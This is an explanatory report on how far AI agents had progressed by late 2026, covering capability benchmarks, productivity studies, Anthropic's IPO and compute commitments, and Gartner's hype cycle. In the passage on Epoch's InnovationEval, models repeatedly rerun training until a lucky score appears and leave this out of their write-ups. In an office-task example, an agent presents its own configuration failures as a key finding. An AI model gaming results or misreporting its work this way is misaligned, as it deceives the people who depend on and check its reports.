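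A one-week horizon still doesn't mean that an agent can replace an employee for a week. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly come with a clear test of success, while an employee deals with colleagues, half-stated requirements and undocumented decisions. The people whose completion times METR used to measure task length were also new to each project, so staff who knew the code would probably have been faster. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which requires something closer to a researcher's judgement. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

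### Whether programmers work faster

Few people inside the leading AI companies seem to doubt that coding agents are useful. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, reports that the vast majority of people he meets at frontier companies and around Silicon Valley now code entirely through AI systems. It also reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, which measures how well a model fixes real bugs in open-source software. Clark has a stake in the matter, and the people he meets are not typical programmers, but engineers at these companies are unlikely to keep using a tool for all their coding if it is useless.

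Developers can misjudge how much time AI saves them. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a summary of METR's research, reports that the AI models of early 2025 slowed experienced developers by 19%. In METR's randomised trial, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%. A manager who relied on their estimates to decide whether to renew an AI subscription would have been misled.

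METR published a follow-up using later tools in February 2026. The results suggested a speed-up, but METR had little confidence in its size because many developers withheld tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI, and those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most. The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date as a description of coding agents. The developers' mistake about their own speed is still a good reason to distrust surveys in which employees estimate how many hours AI saves them.

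### Freelance projects and office work

Outside software, agents started from a much lower level. The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses real freelance assignments in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, which represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $600 per project on average. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and a project counts as automated only if the agent's work is at least as good.

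When the Center for AI Safety announced the index in autumn 2025, the best agent automated six of the 240 projects (2.5%). By mid-2026 the best agent, Anthropic's Fable 5, automated about 38 (15.8%), according to the Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the gain came from changes to the evaluation setup. The evaluators had given the agents better software and added a second agent that criticised each result as a demanding client would, so that the first could revise it.

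One client wanted a 3D model of her engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5 produced a much better ring than earlier models had, but the prongs holding the stone still looked unprofessional. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on was crude and malformed. An automated judge the Center built for such work accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. A buyer who used AI to check the work could therefore have believed that the agent was nearly three times as successful as it was.

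The index also shows why METR's results do not apply to other occupations. Agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. They could not transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some work that would have taken a person hours.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested agents on its employees' work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every one of these tasks had it come from an employee. It had dropped a simpler task, making a basic chart, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.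 An agent can therefore improve a lot while saving an employer little, then take over a whole task once nobody has to fix its output.

Even very high scores on such tests would not show that agents could take over whole occupations. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so somebody has already decided what needs doing.

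### Research on AI itself

Several companies want to build an automated AI researcher. A researcher has to choose experiments well, because each one uses expensive computing time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming. It gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model. The models and human experts decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for all of them. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one powerful chip.

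The main score compares the computing time that a model and the best human expert on each problem need to reach the same result. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and an average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The score of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, whereas before that it took 14 months to double.

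The quality of the final results doubled at a steady rate, about every 14.6 months, and did not show the same speed-up. Models have therefore recently become quicker at reaching good answers, but their answers have not improved to match. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, which is closer to real research, the efficiency of both models they tried fell by half or more, though with so few problems this could be chance.

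None of the 540 model submissions examined contained an invented component, meaning one with no precedent in the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, and most of them combined known methods, as the better models' submissions did. The result therefore does not show that agents are less original than human researchers. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

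In Epoch's InnovationEval, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of chip time to develop a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5's achieved none. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and mostly left this out of their write-ups. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still did not match its method. The test covers only one invention, which few human researchers could have produced on request. The misleading write-ups are a more practical problem, because a person has to check all of the models' work before using any of it.

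Yet agents already seem to be speeding up AI research a great deal. METR studied Anthropic from the inside in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't examine much of the basis for this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

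The two findings are compatible. If an agent writes the code, runs the experiments and cleans the data, a research team can move much faster while people still choose the questions and decide which results to believe.

### Reliability over many steps

Suppose an agent books business trips, each trip takes 50 steps, and the agent gets each step right 98% of the time. If one error is enough to ruin a trip, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance of a perfect booking is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times:

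0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

The agent completes only about 36% of the trips. Small improvements in each step make a large difference:

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Length of task it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 36% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 steps |

Halving an agent's error rate per step from 2% to 1% doubles the length of task it can finish half the time. This may partly explain why METR's horizons grew so quickly while a user watching an agent work step by step might have noticed little change.

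Real agents don't follow the formula exactly, because an error doesn't always ruin the task. A program that contains a mistake often fails to run, and the agent sees the error message and tries again. If an agent repairs half of its errors, only 1% of its steps do lasting damage, and its chance of finishing the trip rises from 36% to 61%. If it repairs nine errors in ten, the chance is about 90%. The critic in the Remote Labor Index helped for the same reason.

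Errors also cluster in particular tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time at about a third and failed every time at another third. If the travel agent made no errors on half of the trips and got 96% of steps right on the other half, its average would still be 98%, but it would complete about 56% of the trips, because it would book all of the easy ones and 13% of the hard ones. Retrying helps less when errors cluster. With independent errors, a second attempt would raise the chance of success from 36% to 60%, but it adds nothing on a task that the agent always fails.

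Some errors go unnoticed and can make the final result wrong even if every later step is done correctly. In one of Epoch's office tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

Models are inconsistent even on very simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a photograph, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently correct across repeated attempts and all four variants. An error rate of 3% can produce a gap like this, since even four independent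 answers would all be right only 89% of the time. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, and more reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text.

The exam tests models on single questions without tools, so it can't show how often an agent would fail at a whole job. It does show why a seller's demonstration, which only has to work once, is weak evidence that the agent will handle all of a customer's 10,000 invoices correctly.

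### The promises against the record

Altman said the first agents might join the workforce in 2025, which came true for programming but hardly anywhere else. The post *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) observed that coding agents were basically the only competent ones so far, and the 2.5% score for freelance work supports this. Altman also wrote that agents would materially change what companies produce. The clearest sign of that is the acceleration at Anthropic, but it came in 2026 and at a company that builds agents.

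His prediction that 2026 would bring systems that arrive at novel insights came true in mathematics. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. They also mention a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, in the proof-checking language Lean. Mathematics may have moved ahead of work that depends on judgement partly because computers can check a proof step by step.

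In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In October 2025 OpenAI set goals of building an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. Interns usually work under supervision on problems someone else has chosen, and the best models can now do much of that work.

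None of the promises that have come due has failed completely, but they used words like "join", "insight" and "intern", which are vague enough to make failure hard to show. Huang's multi-trillion-dollar opportunity and Google's universal assistant had no deadlines. In software, agents gained the promised abilities within about a year, and those abilities are enough to explain why a company would buy a coding agent in late 2026. Hype may still help explain the money that companies committed before then, some of which paid for the improvement. Hype is a stronger explanation in freelance and office work, where companies were selling "digital labor" in early 2025 and the best agents still failed at most projects more than a year later.

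| Promise or forecast | Date | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code (Amodei) | September 2025 | Late: common at AI companies by May 2026, but not shown for programmers in general |
| First agents join the workforce (Altman) | 2025 | On time in software; late in most other work |
| Agents materially change companies' output (Altman) | 2025 | Late: the best evidence comes from AI research in 2026 |
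| Research assistant at intern level (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Roughly on time, for well-specified problems |
| Systems that arrive at novel insights (Altman) | 2026 | On time in mathematics; not yet in Epoch's test of inventing a training method |
| Software tasks of 24 hours, half the time (Cotra, an outside forecaster) | End of 2026 | Early: about a working week by November |
| Robots that do tasks in the physical world (Altman) | 2027 | Not yet due |
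| Full AI researcher (OpenAI) | March 2028 | Not yet due; people still choose the questions and check the results |

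## How promises about agents raise money

In 2025 the best agent could complete only six of 240 freelance projects, but investors were already investing in the expectation that agents would do far more. That year AI firms took 61% of the world's venture capital (money that investment funds put into young private companies in return for shares), up from 30% in 2022. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* puts the 2025 sum at $258.7 billion out of $427.1 billion. Crunchbase, a commercial database that counts differently, put the AI share at about 80%, or some $242 billion, in the first quarter of 2026.

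AI's rising share of venture investment makes the growth in AI funding look larger than it was, because investment in everything else fell from more than $540 billion in 2021 to about $168 billion in 2025. AI firms had already raised $257.3 billion in 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. Their funding fell by half, to $123.6 billion in 2023, and then recovered. Promises about agents can explain at most part of this recovery, because $109.3 billion of the 2025 money went to computing infrastructure and hosting firms. Most AI start-ups received little of the 2025 money, since deals of more than $100 million made up 73% of the total and the median deal was worth $5 million.

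### How much of the money went to agents

Estimates of how much money "agent" companies have raised differ about tenfold, depending on which companies are counted. CB Insights, a commercial tracker, counted $3.8 billion for agent start-ups in 2024, nearly three times its 2023 figure, which was therefore about $1.3 billion. The OECD counted $15.3 billion in 2023 for generative AI firms, whose models produce text, images or code. Many of these firms now say they sell agents, and a tracker that counted the whole group as agent companies on that basis would report about twelve times as much agent funding for 2023 as CB Insights did.

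The classification of a single company can also change the total for agent investment dramatically. Anthropic, which earns much of its revenue from the coding agent Claude Code, raised $65 billion in one round in May 2026. It could reasonably be classed as either an agent company or a model company, but counting that round as agent investment would add 17 times as much money as CB Insights found in all of 2024.

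The label "agent" in a funding table thus reflects the tracker's definition more than investors' choices. The broader AI totals have a milder form of this problem, since the OECD identifies AI firms partly by searching for keywords in their business descriptions. A company that rewrites its description can enter the statistics without changing its product. It is more informative to trace one company's money from the promises that raised it to the expenses it covered, and Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 left an unusually full record.

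### From wages to a market of $30 trillion

In August 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market, the yearly revenue it could earn if it won every possible customer, was more than $30 trillion. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’* that this is roughly the size of the US economy and a quarter of the world's.

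Anthropic reportedly estimated the size of its market from all the work that AI models could do, in fields such as law, accounting and engineering, whereas a software company would normally start from what businesses spend on software. The venture investor Alex Brunicki explained to Nolan that if an agent does a job from start to finish, its market is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

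A hypothetical accounting firm pays 20 bookkeepers $50,000 a year each and spends $20,000 a year on software. A company selling it a better spreadsheet has a market of $20,000, while a company selling it an agent that keeps the books can claim the $1 million payroll as its market. The second market is fifty times larger because the seller counts wages instead of software spending, which doesn't require any improvement in the agent.

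The seller would collect only part of that payroll, perhaps $100,000 if nobody else sold such an agent and much less if several companies did. Brunicki made a similar point about Anthropic, whose customers may turn to specialised models built on cheaper open-source systems. To estimate Anthropic's revenue from the $30 trillion in wages, an investor has to multiply that figure by the share of the work that agents can do, their price as a fraction of the wage, and Anthropic's share of sales. Nobody knows these three numbers. The values below are invented, and each is only twice the one to its left.

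| | Cautious | Middle | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that agents can do | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Price, as a share of the wage | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Anthropic's share of sales | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| Anthropic's yearly revenue | $19 billion | $150 billion | $1.2 trillion |

The cautious figure is less than Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the hopeful one is far more than any company has ever earned in a year. A market claim consistent with both figures hardly limits what the shares could be worth.

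SpaceX, which sells AI as well as rocket launches, estimated its market at $28.5 trillion before selling shares to the public in June 2026. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that AI made up $26.5 trillion of that. SpaceX and Anthropic presumably count many of the same wages as potential revenue, and they can't both collect them. Uber used the same method in 2019, when it estimated its market at $6 trillion by valuing every mile people travel by private car and public transport. Analysts called that marketing. Uber's 2024 revenue was about $44 billion, less than 1% of the estimate. But the company was profitable by then, so an absurd market claim is weak evidence against the business that makes it.

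Brunicki expected professional investors to treat the $30 trillion as a kind of mission statement and to build their own forecasts from contracts and planned products. He thought small investors were more likely to take it at face value. If he is right, the figure mainly influences the people least able to check it.

### From a market to a valuation

Anthropic's valuation had risen steeply before the $30 trillion figure became public. According to the research firm Sacra, the company announced the $65 billion round on 28 May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. The investors, led by Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, bought about 7% of the company. The promise that agents would do the work of employees had circulated long before then and may have influenced them, but they could also look at the company's sales.

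Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which scales up a recent period's sales to a full year, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May and had passed $65 billion by the end of July. A run rate makes a fast-growing company look bigger than its annual revenue does, because it assumes that every month of the year will be as good as the latest. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter issue on Anthropic's accounts, that actual revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion. It was $386 million in 2024 and $41 million in 2023.

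The $965 billion valuation was about 20 times Anthropic's run rate, or about 49 times its revenue in the twelve months to June. For comparison, Nolan cites 199 internet companies that Morgan Stanley tracked in October 1999, shortly before the crash. Together they were worth $450 billion, about 21 times their sales of $21 billion.

Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a note for the data company PitchBook, calculated that justifying a price of $965 billion would require revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with 40% to 50% of it left after the direct costs of serving customers. That revenue is seven to ten times the run rate in May, but only 1.2% to 1.5% of the $30 trillion addressable market. A huge addressable market is therefore useful to a seller of shares, because it makes a target that no company has reached so quickly look small by comparison.

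Anthropic's public sale of shares offers a rough test of how much the claim about its addressable market moved the price. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings*, reports that in August some of the company's backers expected a valuation of $2 trillion or more, which would require earnings like Amazon's. Anthropic then told investors that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter, when revenue had more than doubled. Parekh writes that some investors began to talk of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion instead. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, reports that the top of the price range set on 10 November implied a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The addressable market was presumably as large as it had been in August, but sales growth had slowed and the stock market was falling.

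Demand was still strong on the first day of trading. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, a record for an IPO, at $83 a share. The shares opened at $111.50, and the company was briefly valued at more than $2 trillion. They closed at $97, which valued it at $1.3 trillion according to *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026). The $1.3 trillion figure evidently leaves out some shares that the earlier figures included. Using the same share count as the earlier valuation of $1.4 trillion at $78 a share, the closing price implies about $1.7 trillion.

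### From a valuation to bills

A high valuation lets a company raise billions while selling only a small stake, and sign contracts that a smaller company could not. Anthropic disclosed its contracts, most of them for computing power, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that US law requires before a public sale of shares.

Reporters who read the prospectus gave very different totals. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the low end at $542 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) lists seven contracts worth $630 billion, 70% of which by value Anthropic cannot cancel. The totals differ mostly because some include items, such as leases on chips, that others leave out. An amendment on 10 November gave $900.9 billion for all purchases and leases, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch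 to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). The firmest part may be the minimum that Anthropic owes three cloud companies whether or not it uses their machines. A newsletter item, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), gives this minimum as $121.3 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, and adds that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity.

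The timing of Anthropic's bills shows the pressure more clearly than their total. The company owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months from October 2026, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue, which is $67 billion. Its commitments reach $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If that figure includes the first year's bills, the remaining $381 billion falls due over the following three and a quarter years, or about $117 billion a year.

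In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 48 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue. To keep that ratio while paying $117 billion a year for compute, it would need yearly sales of about $240 billion. It reportedly aims for close to $200 billion by the end of the decade. At that level, it would spend 59 cents of every dollar on compute, even if it ordered no more.

Customers have made no comparable commitment. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June, the company had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. It has been offering discounts to customers who sign up for several years with a minimum payment, and the prospectus gives the reason: "We must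 grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments.

Here the promise has become a requirement in van Lente's sense, though for sales staff rather than engineers. They have to bring in perhaps $240 billion a year because the company has ordered the machines. Even a manager who thought agents needed another year of testing would have a reason to sell them now.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described this as a gamble on timing. At a conference in December 2025 he said the company had to arrange capacity years before it knew how much revenue that capacity would bring. If it ordered too little, customers would go to competitors, and if it ordered too much, it might be unable to pay. He said the company planned around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile of its expectations. That still leaves roughly a one-in-ten chance that growth falls short of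 the plan, and such odds are hard to estimate for a company whose revenue has just grown 14-fold in a year.

Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research into future models, about four times what it cost to run models for customers. One purpose of that research is what the prospectus calls "closing the loop", or having AI help to build its successors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads this as the core of the business plan and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if the effort fails. OpenAI has set a date for its automated researcher, and Anthropic has made a similar goal part of its case to shareholders.

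Investors' money pays for this research, so Anthropic is a case where money helps in the model of belief and investment. We cannot tell from this alone whether Anthropic would have raised the money without the bolder promises.

### Suppliers who invest in their customers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to Anthropic, own parts of it, buy its models and compete with it. According to the investment firm InterCapital, Amazon has agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. If Anthropic paid in equal instalments, the full $25 billion would cover about the first two and a half years of payments.

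Forlini reports that Anthropic has now started to lease equipment for its own data centres, with potential financing of $42 billion from the chip designer Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range at $70 to $78 as Roadshow Begins* (2026) describes a separate, conditional placement of $26 billion that Anthropic planned alongside its public sale of shares. Basis Desk's *Anthropic Sets $70-$78 IPO Range for $1.4T Nasdaq Debut* (2026), an AI-written news item, names Nvidia and Google as the buyers. Many of these partners hold non-voting shares, so they have a large financial interest in Anthropic's success but little formal control over how the company pursues it.

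Rolfes told Morningstar, in *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, that the cloud companies were "essentially financing their customer", and that Nvidia was doing something similar by backing OpenAI's debts while OpenAI bought its chips. The danger is that demand looks less dependent on this financing than it is. Amazon reports Anthropic's rent as sales, its shareholders see growing demand for AI, and its higher share price makes the next investment easier. If Anthropic got into trouble, Amazon would lose both a customer and part of its investment.

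Such deals can make sense, because a supplier may know better than an outside bank what its customer's business is worth, and it can take back the machines if the customer stops paying. The circular payments inflate the suppliers' sales much more than Anthropic's. Customers outside the five largest brought in 79% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to Sacra. The number of businesses that spend over $100,000 a year with Anthropic has grown from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900, and most of them own no shares in it.

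### Whether a label can raise money by itself

Anthropic's promises, products and revenue all grew together, so we can't tell from its history what effect the promises had on their own. Some companies' name changes in the late 1990s come closer to an experiment, because adding ".com" or a similar word changed the promise overnight without changing the business.

*A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied 95 companies on US stock markets that changed to internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74% more than expected from the wider market or similar companies, and the gain did not soon fade. Companies with little or no internet business gained about as much as real internet companies did, which makes the gains harder to explain as a sensible response to companies expanding online.

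After the crash, the effect reversed. Cooper and other colleagues found in 2005 that shares in companies that dropped the internet label gained about 64% over the 60 days around the announcement.

The evidence on AI start-ups is weaker. In 2019 the London investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed 2,830 European start-ups that were described as AI companies, and in about 40% of them it found no evidence that AI mattered to the product. It also reported that start-ups with the AI label raised 15% to 50% more in a funding round than other software companies. Real AI companies may simply need more money, since they have to pay for specialists and computing power, so the label did not necessarily cause the whole difference. Nor had all 40% lied, because outside databases had often applied the label. The start-ups had little reason to correct it. (Some companies did lie, and regulators have brought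 fraud cases against them.)

The internet study is strong evidence that a label can raise a share price when the business has not changed. But it covers mostly small companies that investors knew little about. An agent start-up with no published accounts resembles those companies, but Anthropic in late 2026 does not, because it has audited accounts and thousands of large customers.

Anthropic in early 2025 is a closer match. In the first quarter, it made $376 million and spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue. Anyone who invested then was paying for work that agents could not yet do, so promises are more likely to have influenced those early rounds.

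### Whether the boom is a bubble

Gary Gensler, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said in November 2026 that AI was already a bubble. His main evidence was spending on data centres and chips, which some estimates put at $800 billion a year. The European Central Bank cites forecasts that the largest US technology companies could spend $5.5 trillion in total by 2030. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports the bank's finding that AI spending had pushed most of the big US cloud companies into negative free cash flow this year, meaning they spent more than their businesses brought in. They borrow to fill the gap, and some of the debt does not appear on their balance sheets. *Should we fear an artificial intelligence bubble bust?* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that only months earlier the tech giants had been using spare cash to buy back their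 own shares.

Customers have also begun to watch what agents cost. Landymore describes some who set spending limits or moved part of their work to cheaper Chinese models, and one company that reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in one month. This is a serious problem for companies that sell agents, because their own bills are fixed years ahead while their customers can leave at any time.

The best reply is that revenue has followed the investment, which it never did for most of the internet companies of 1999. Anthropic's compute costs fell from $2.51 to 48 cents per dollar of revenue in five quarters, and it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but about $72 billion of that was an accounting entry. Investors held notes they could convert into shares, so the value of what Anthropic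 owed them rose with its valuation. Over the same six months the business produced $3.9 billion in cash. Nvidia's quarterly revenue more than doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, but this is weaker evidence because much of that revenue comes from the same spending that worries Gensler.

Anthropic's revenue shows that it has a real business, but its share price depends on how much that business will earn in the 2030s. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value between the end of 1999 and the autumn of 2001, and many people who had been right about online shopping lost most of their money, even though Amazon went on to become one of the largest companies in the world.

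A fall in share prices doesn't show whether the technology works either. In the week of Anthropic's listing, the Nasdaq exchange had its worst week since 2020, losing 10% and more than $4 trillion in value. Croucher interprets this as a judgement on how companies finance AI, not on whether AI works. Investors also had reasons to sell that had nothing to do with how well agents worked. The US central bank was raising interest rates, which makes distant profits less valuable, and Nvidia's shares fell 23% after Jensen Huang resigned over a personal scandal. The board reinstated him the following Monday.

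The contracts would still be binding after a crash. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and has since raised $81.3 billion more. Together, these sums would cover its committed bills until about the end of 2028, assuming no revenue and no other costs. After that, if investors had lost interest, the money would have to come from the businesses that buy its agents.

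## How analysts and buyers turn promises into deployment

A business buying an AI agent has to choose between products it can't fully test in advance, from sellers who make similar promises. Many large organisations therefore pay industry analysts, firms that study technology suppliers and advise customers on what to buy and when. Pollock and Williams, in *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future*, describe how this trade grew from a few mostly North American firms in the 1970s into a $6 billion industry of several hundred, with Gartner as the clear leader.

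### From a sales pitch to a budget

Software companies present their products and plans to analysts in meetings called briefings. Analysts usually want more detail than investors do, such as delivery dates and a believable plan for getting the product into use. Analysts are worth persuading because they talk directly to buyers. *The Valorising Pitch*, in the Journal of Management Studies, points out that analysts also put young companies into rankings and procurement lists, and that an unimpressed analyst may warn buyers off. *Why You Should Engage With Analysts* (King and D'Amico, 2025) tells founders that relations with analysts can determine whether they succeed in selling to large businesses, though many founders dismiss engaging with analysts as "pay-to-play".

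Juvo, a financial start-up founded in 2014, shows what a successful analyst briefing can do. It used records of how people topped up their prepaid phones to build a financial identity for those without a bank history. Analysts did not know whether to classify the product as credit scoring, mobile analytics or something else, so they risked overlooking it. Juvo then hired analyst-relations specialists, who helped it present the product as "Financial Identity as a Service". Analysts accepted this as a new category, *Forbes* wrote about it, and large financial companies, including Mastercard, began to help build the market.

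A category is useful to buyers because they can budget for it. Once analysts have defined a market for, say, claims-handling agents, they can estimate its size, list its sellers and rank them. An insurer can then add a line to next year's budget and invite the listed sellers to bid. A seller outside the category may never be invited. One software producer lost a contract because it had failed to position itself in Gartner's new category for customer relationship software. Sellers know this, and many of them call analysts whenever a report names a fast-growing new market.

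Analysts also adjust categories to suit their clients and their charts. Gartner's Magic Quadrant, a chart that ranks the sellers in a market, works best with about 15 to 25 sellers. If the chart gets too crowded, an analyst may split the category in two, even when the products have not really diverged. If only five sellers are left, clients have little reason to call for advice, and the analyst may drop the category. Gartner once replaced a single category for customer relationship software with the 16 that clients asked about most. A new category for agents is therefore good evidence that buyers are asking about agents, but weaker evidence that the products work.

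### Gartner's hype cycle

Gartner's hype cycle is meant to help clients decide when to buy. Jackie Fenn, then in her first year as an analyst there, drew the chart in 1995. It plots expectations of a technology against time, and Gartner's *2026年代理型AI技术成熟度曲线* (2026), the Chinese edition of its chart for agents, describes five phases:

- Innovation trigger: a breakthrough or a product launch gets people talking.
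- Peak of inflated expectations: more people use the technology, but there is still more hype than proof.
- Trough of disillusionment: the excitement wears off as early users report poor performance and low returns.
- Slope of enlightenment: early users see some benefits, and others learn how to adapt the technology to their own organisations.
- Plateau of productivity: the technology goes mainstream.

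Technologies often take three to five years to move along the line, according to Gartner, and some never reach the end. Fenn built the line by joining a bell-shaped curve of excitement, which rises and falls quickly, to an S-shaped curve of performance, which improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The resulting picture is memorable, but its left half shows how people feel about a technology, while its right half shows how well the technology works.

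A Gartner analyst decides where to put a technology on the chart by looking at market forecasts, briefings from sellers, conversations with clients and sometimes Google search trends. Colleagues then challenge the choice, and 50 or 60 of them may argue over a single chart. Gartner's analysts describe the placement as a judgement call, and some admit that less experienced colleagues tend to move technologies forward every year without much evidence. One described a rule against moving a technology backwards, because that would mean admitting a mistake, although in 2024 Gartner moved two AI technologies backwards. If analysts usually follow the rule, they will correct pessimistic errors more readily than optimistic ones.

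Buyers and sellers act on these positions. One analyst said that large American banks have based innovation budgets on the charts, and another recalled clients who had bought a technology early because of its position and then couldn't deploy it. Some sellers change their product plans to match. Using the chart therefore changes what people do, which MacKenzie calls effective performativity.

Researchers have twice compared Gartner's hype cycle with real technologies, and it did badly both times. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 energy and utility technologies through Gartner's reports from 2003 to 2009. For tidal power, solar panels and power stations that turn coal into gas, they also counted news articles and online searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's method and suggested that its analysts use a mathematical model to measure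 a technology's progress. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found mismatches with its reports. They still thought peaks, disappointments and recoveries were worth studying, though not necessarily with Gartner's model.

A peak is also hard to recognise before expectations have fallen. Pragmatic Coders' *We analyzed 4 years of Gartner's AI hype* reports that Gartner's 2025 chart put agents at the peak and generative AI in the trough. Yet AI firms received most of the world's venture capital that year. Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* reports that three researchers tested Gartner's claim that generative AI had passed its peak and found that public evidence did not support it. Corporate users may well have been disappointed while investors grew more excited, which a chart with a single line can't show.

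### What Gartner has forecast for agents

In April 2026 Gartner gave AI agents their own Hype Cycle chart, and *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* still puts them at the peak. In Gartner's survey of technology executives, only 17% of organisations had deployed agents, but more than 60% expected to do so within two years, the fastest planned adoption of any emerging technology in the survey. Most existing deployments were narrow, and Gartner judged fully autonomous agents unready for most business uses.

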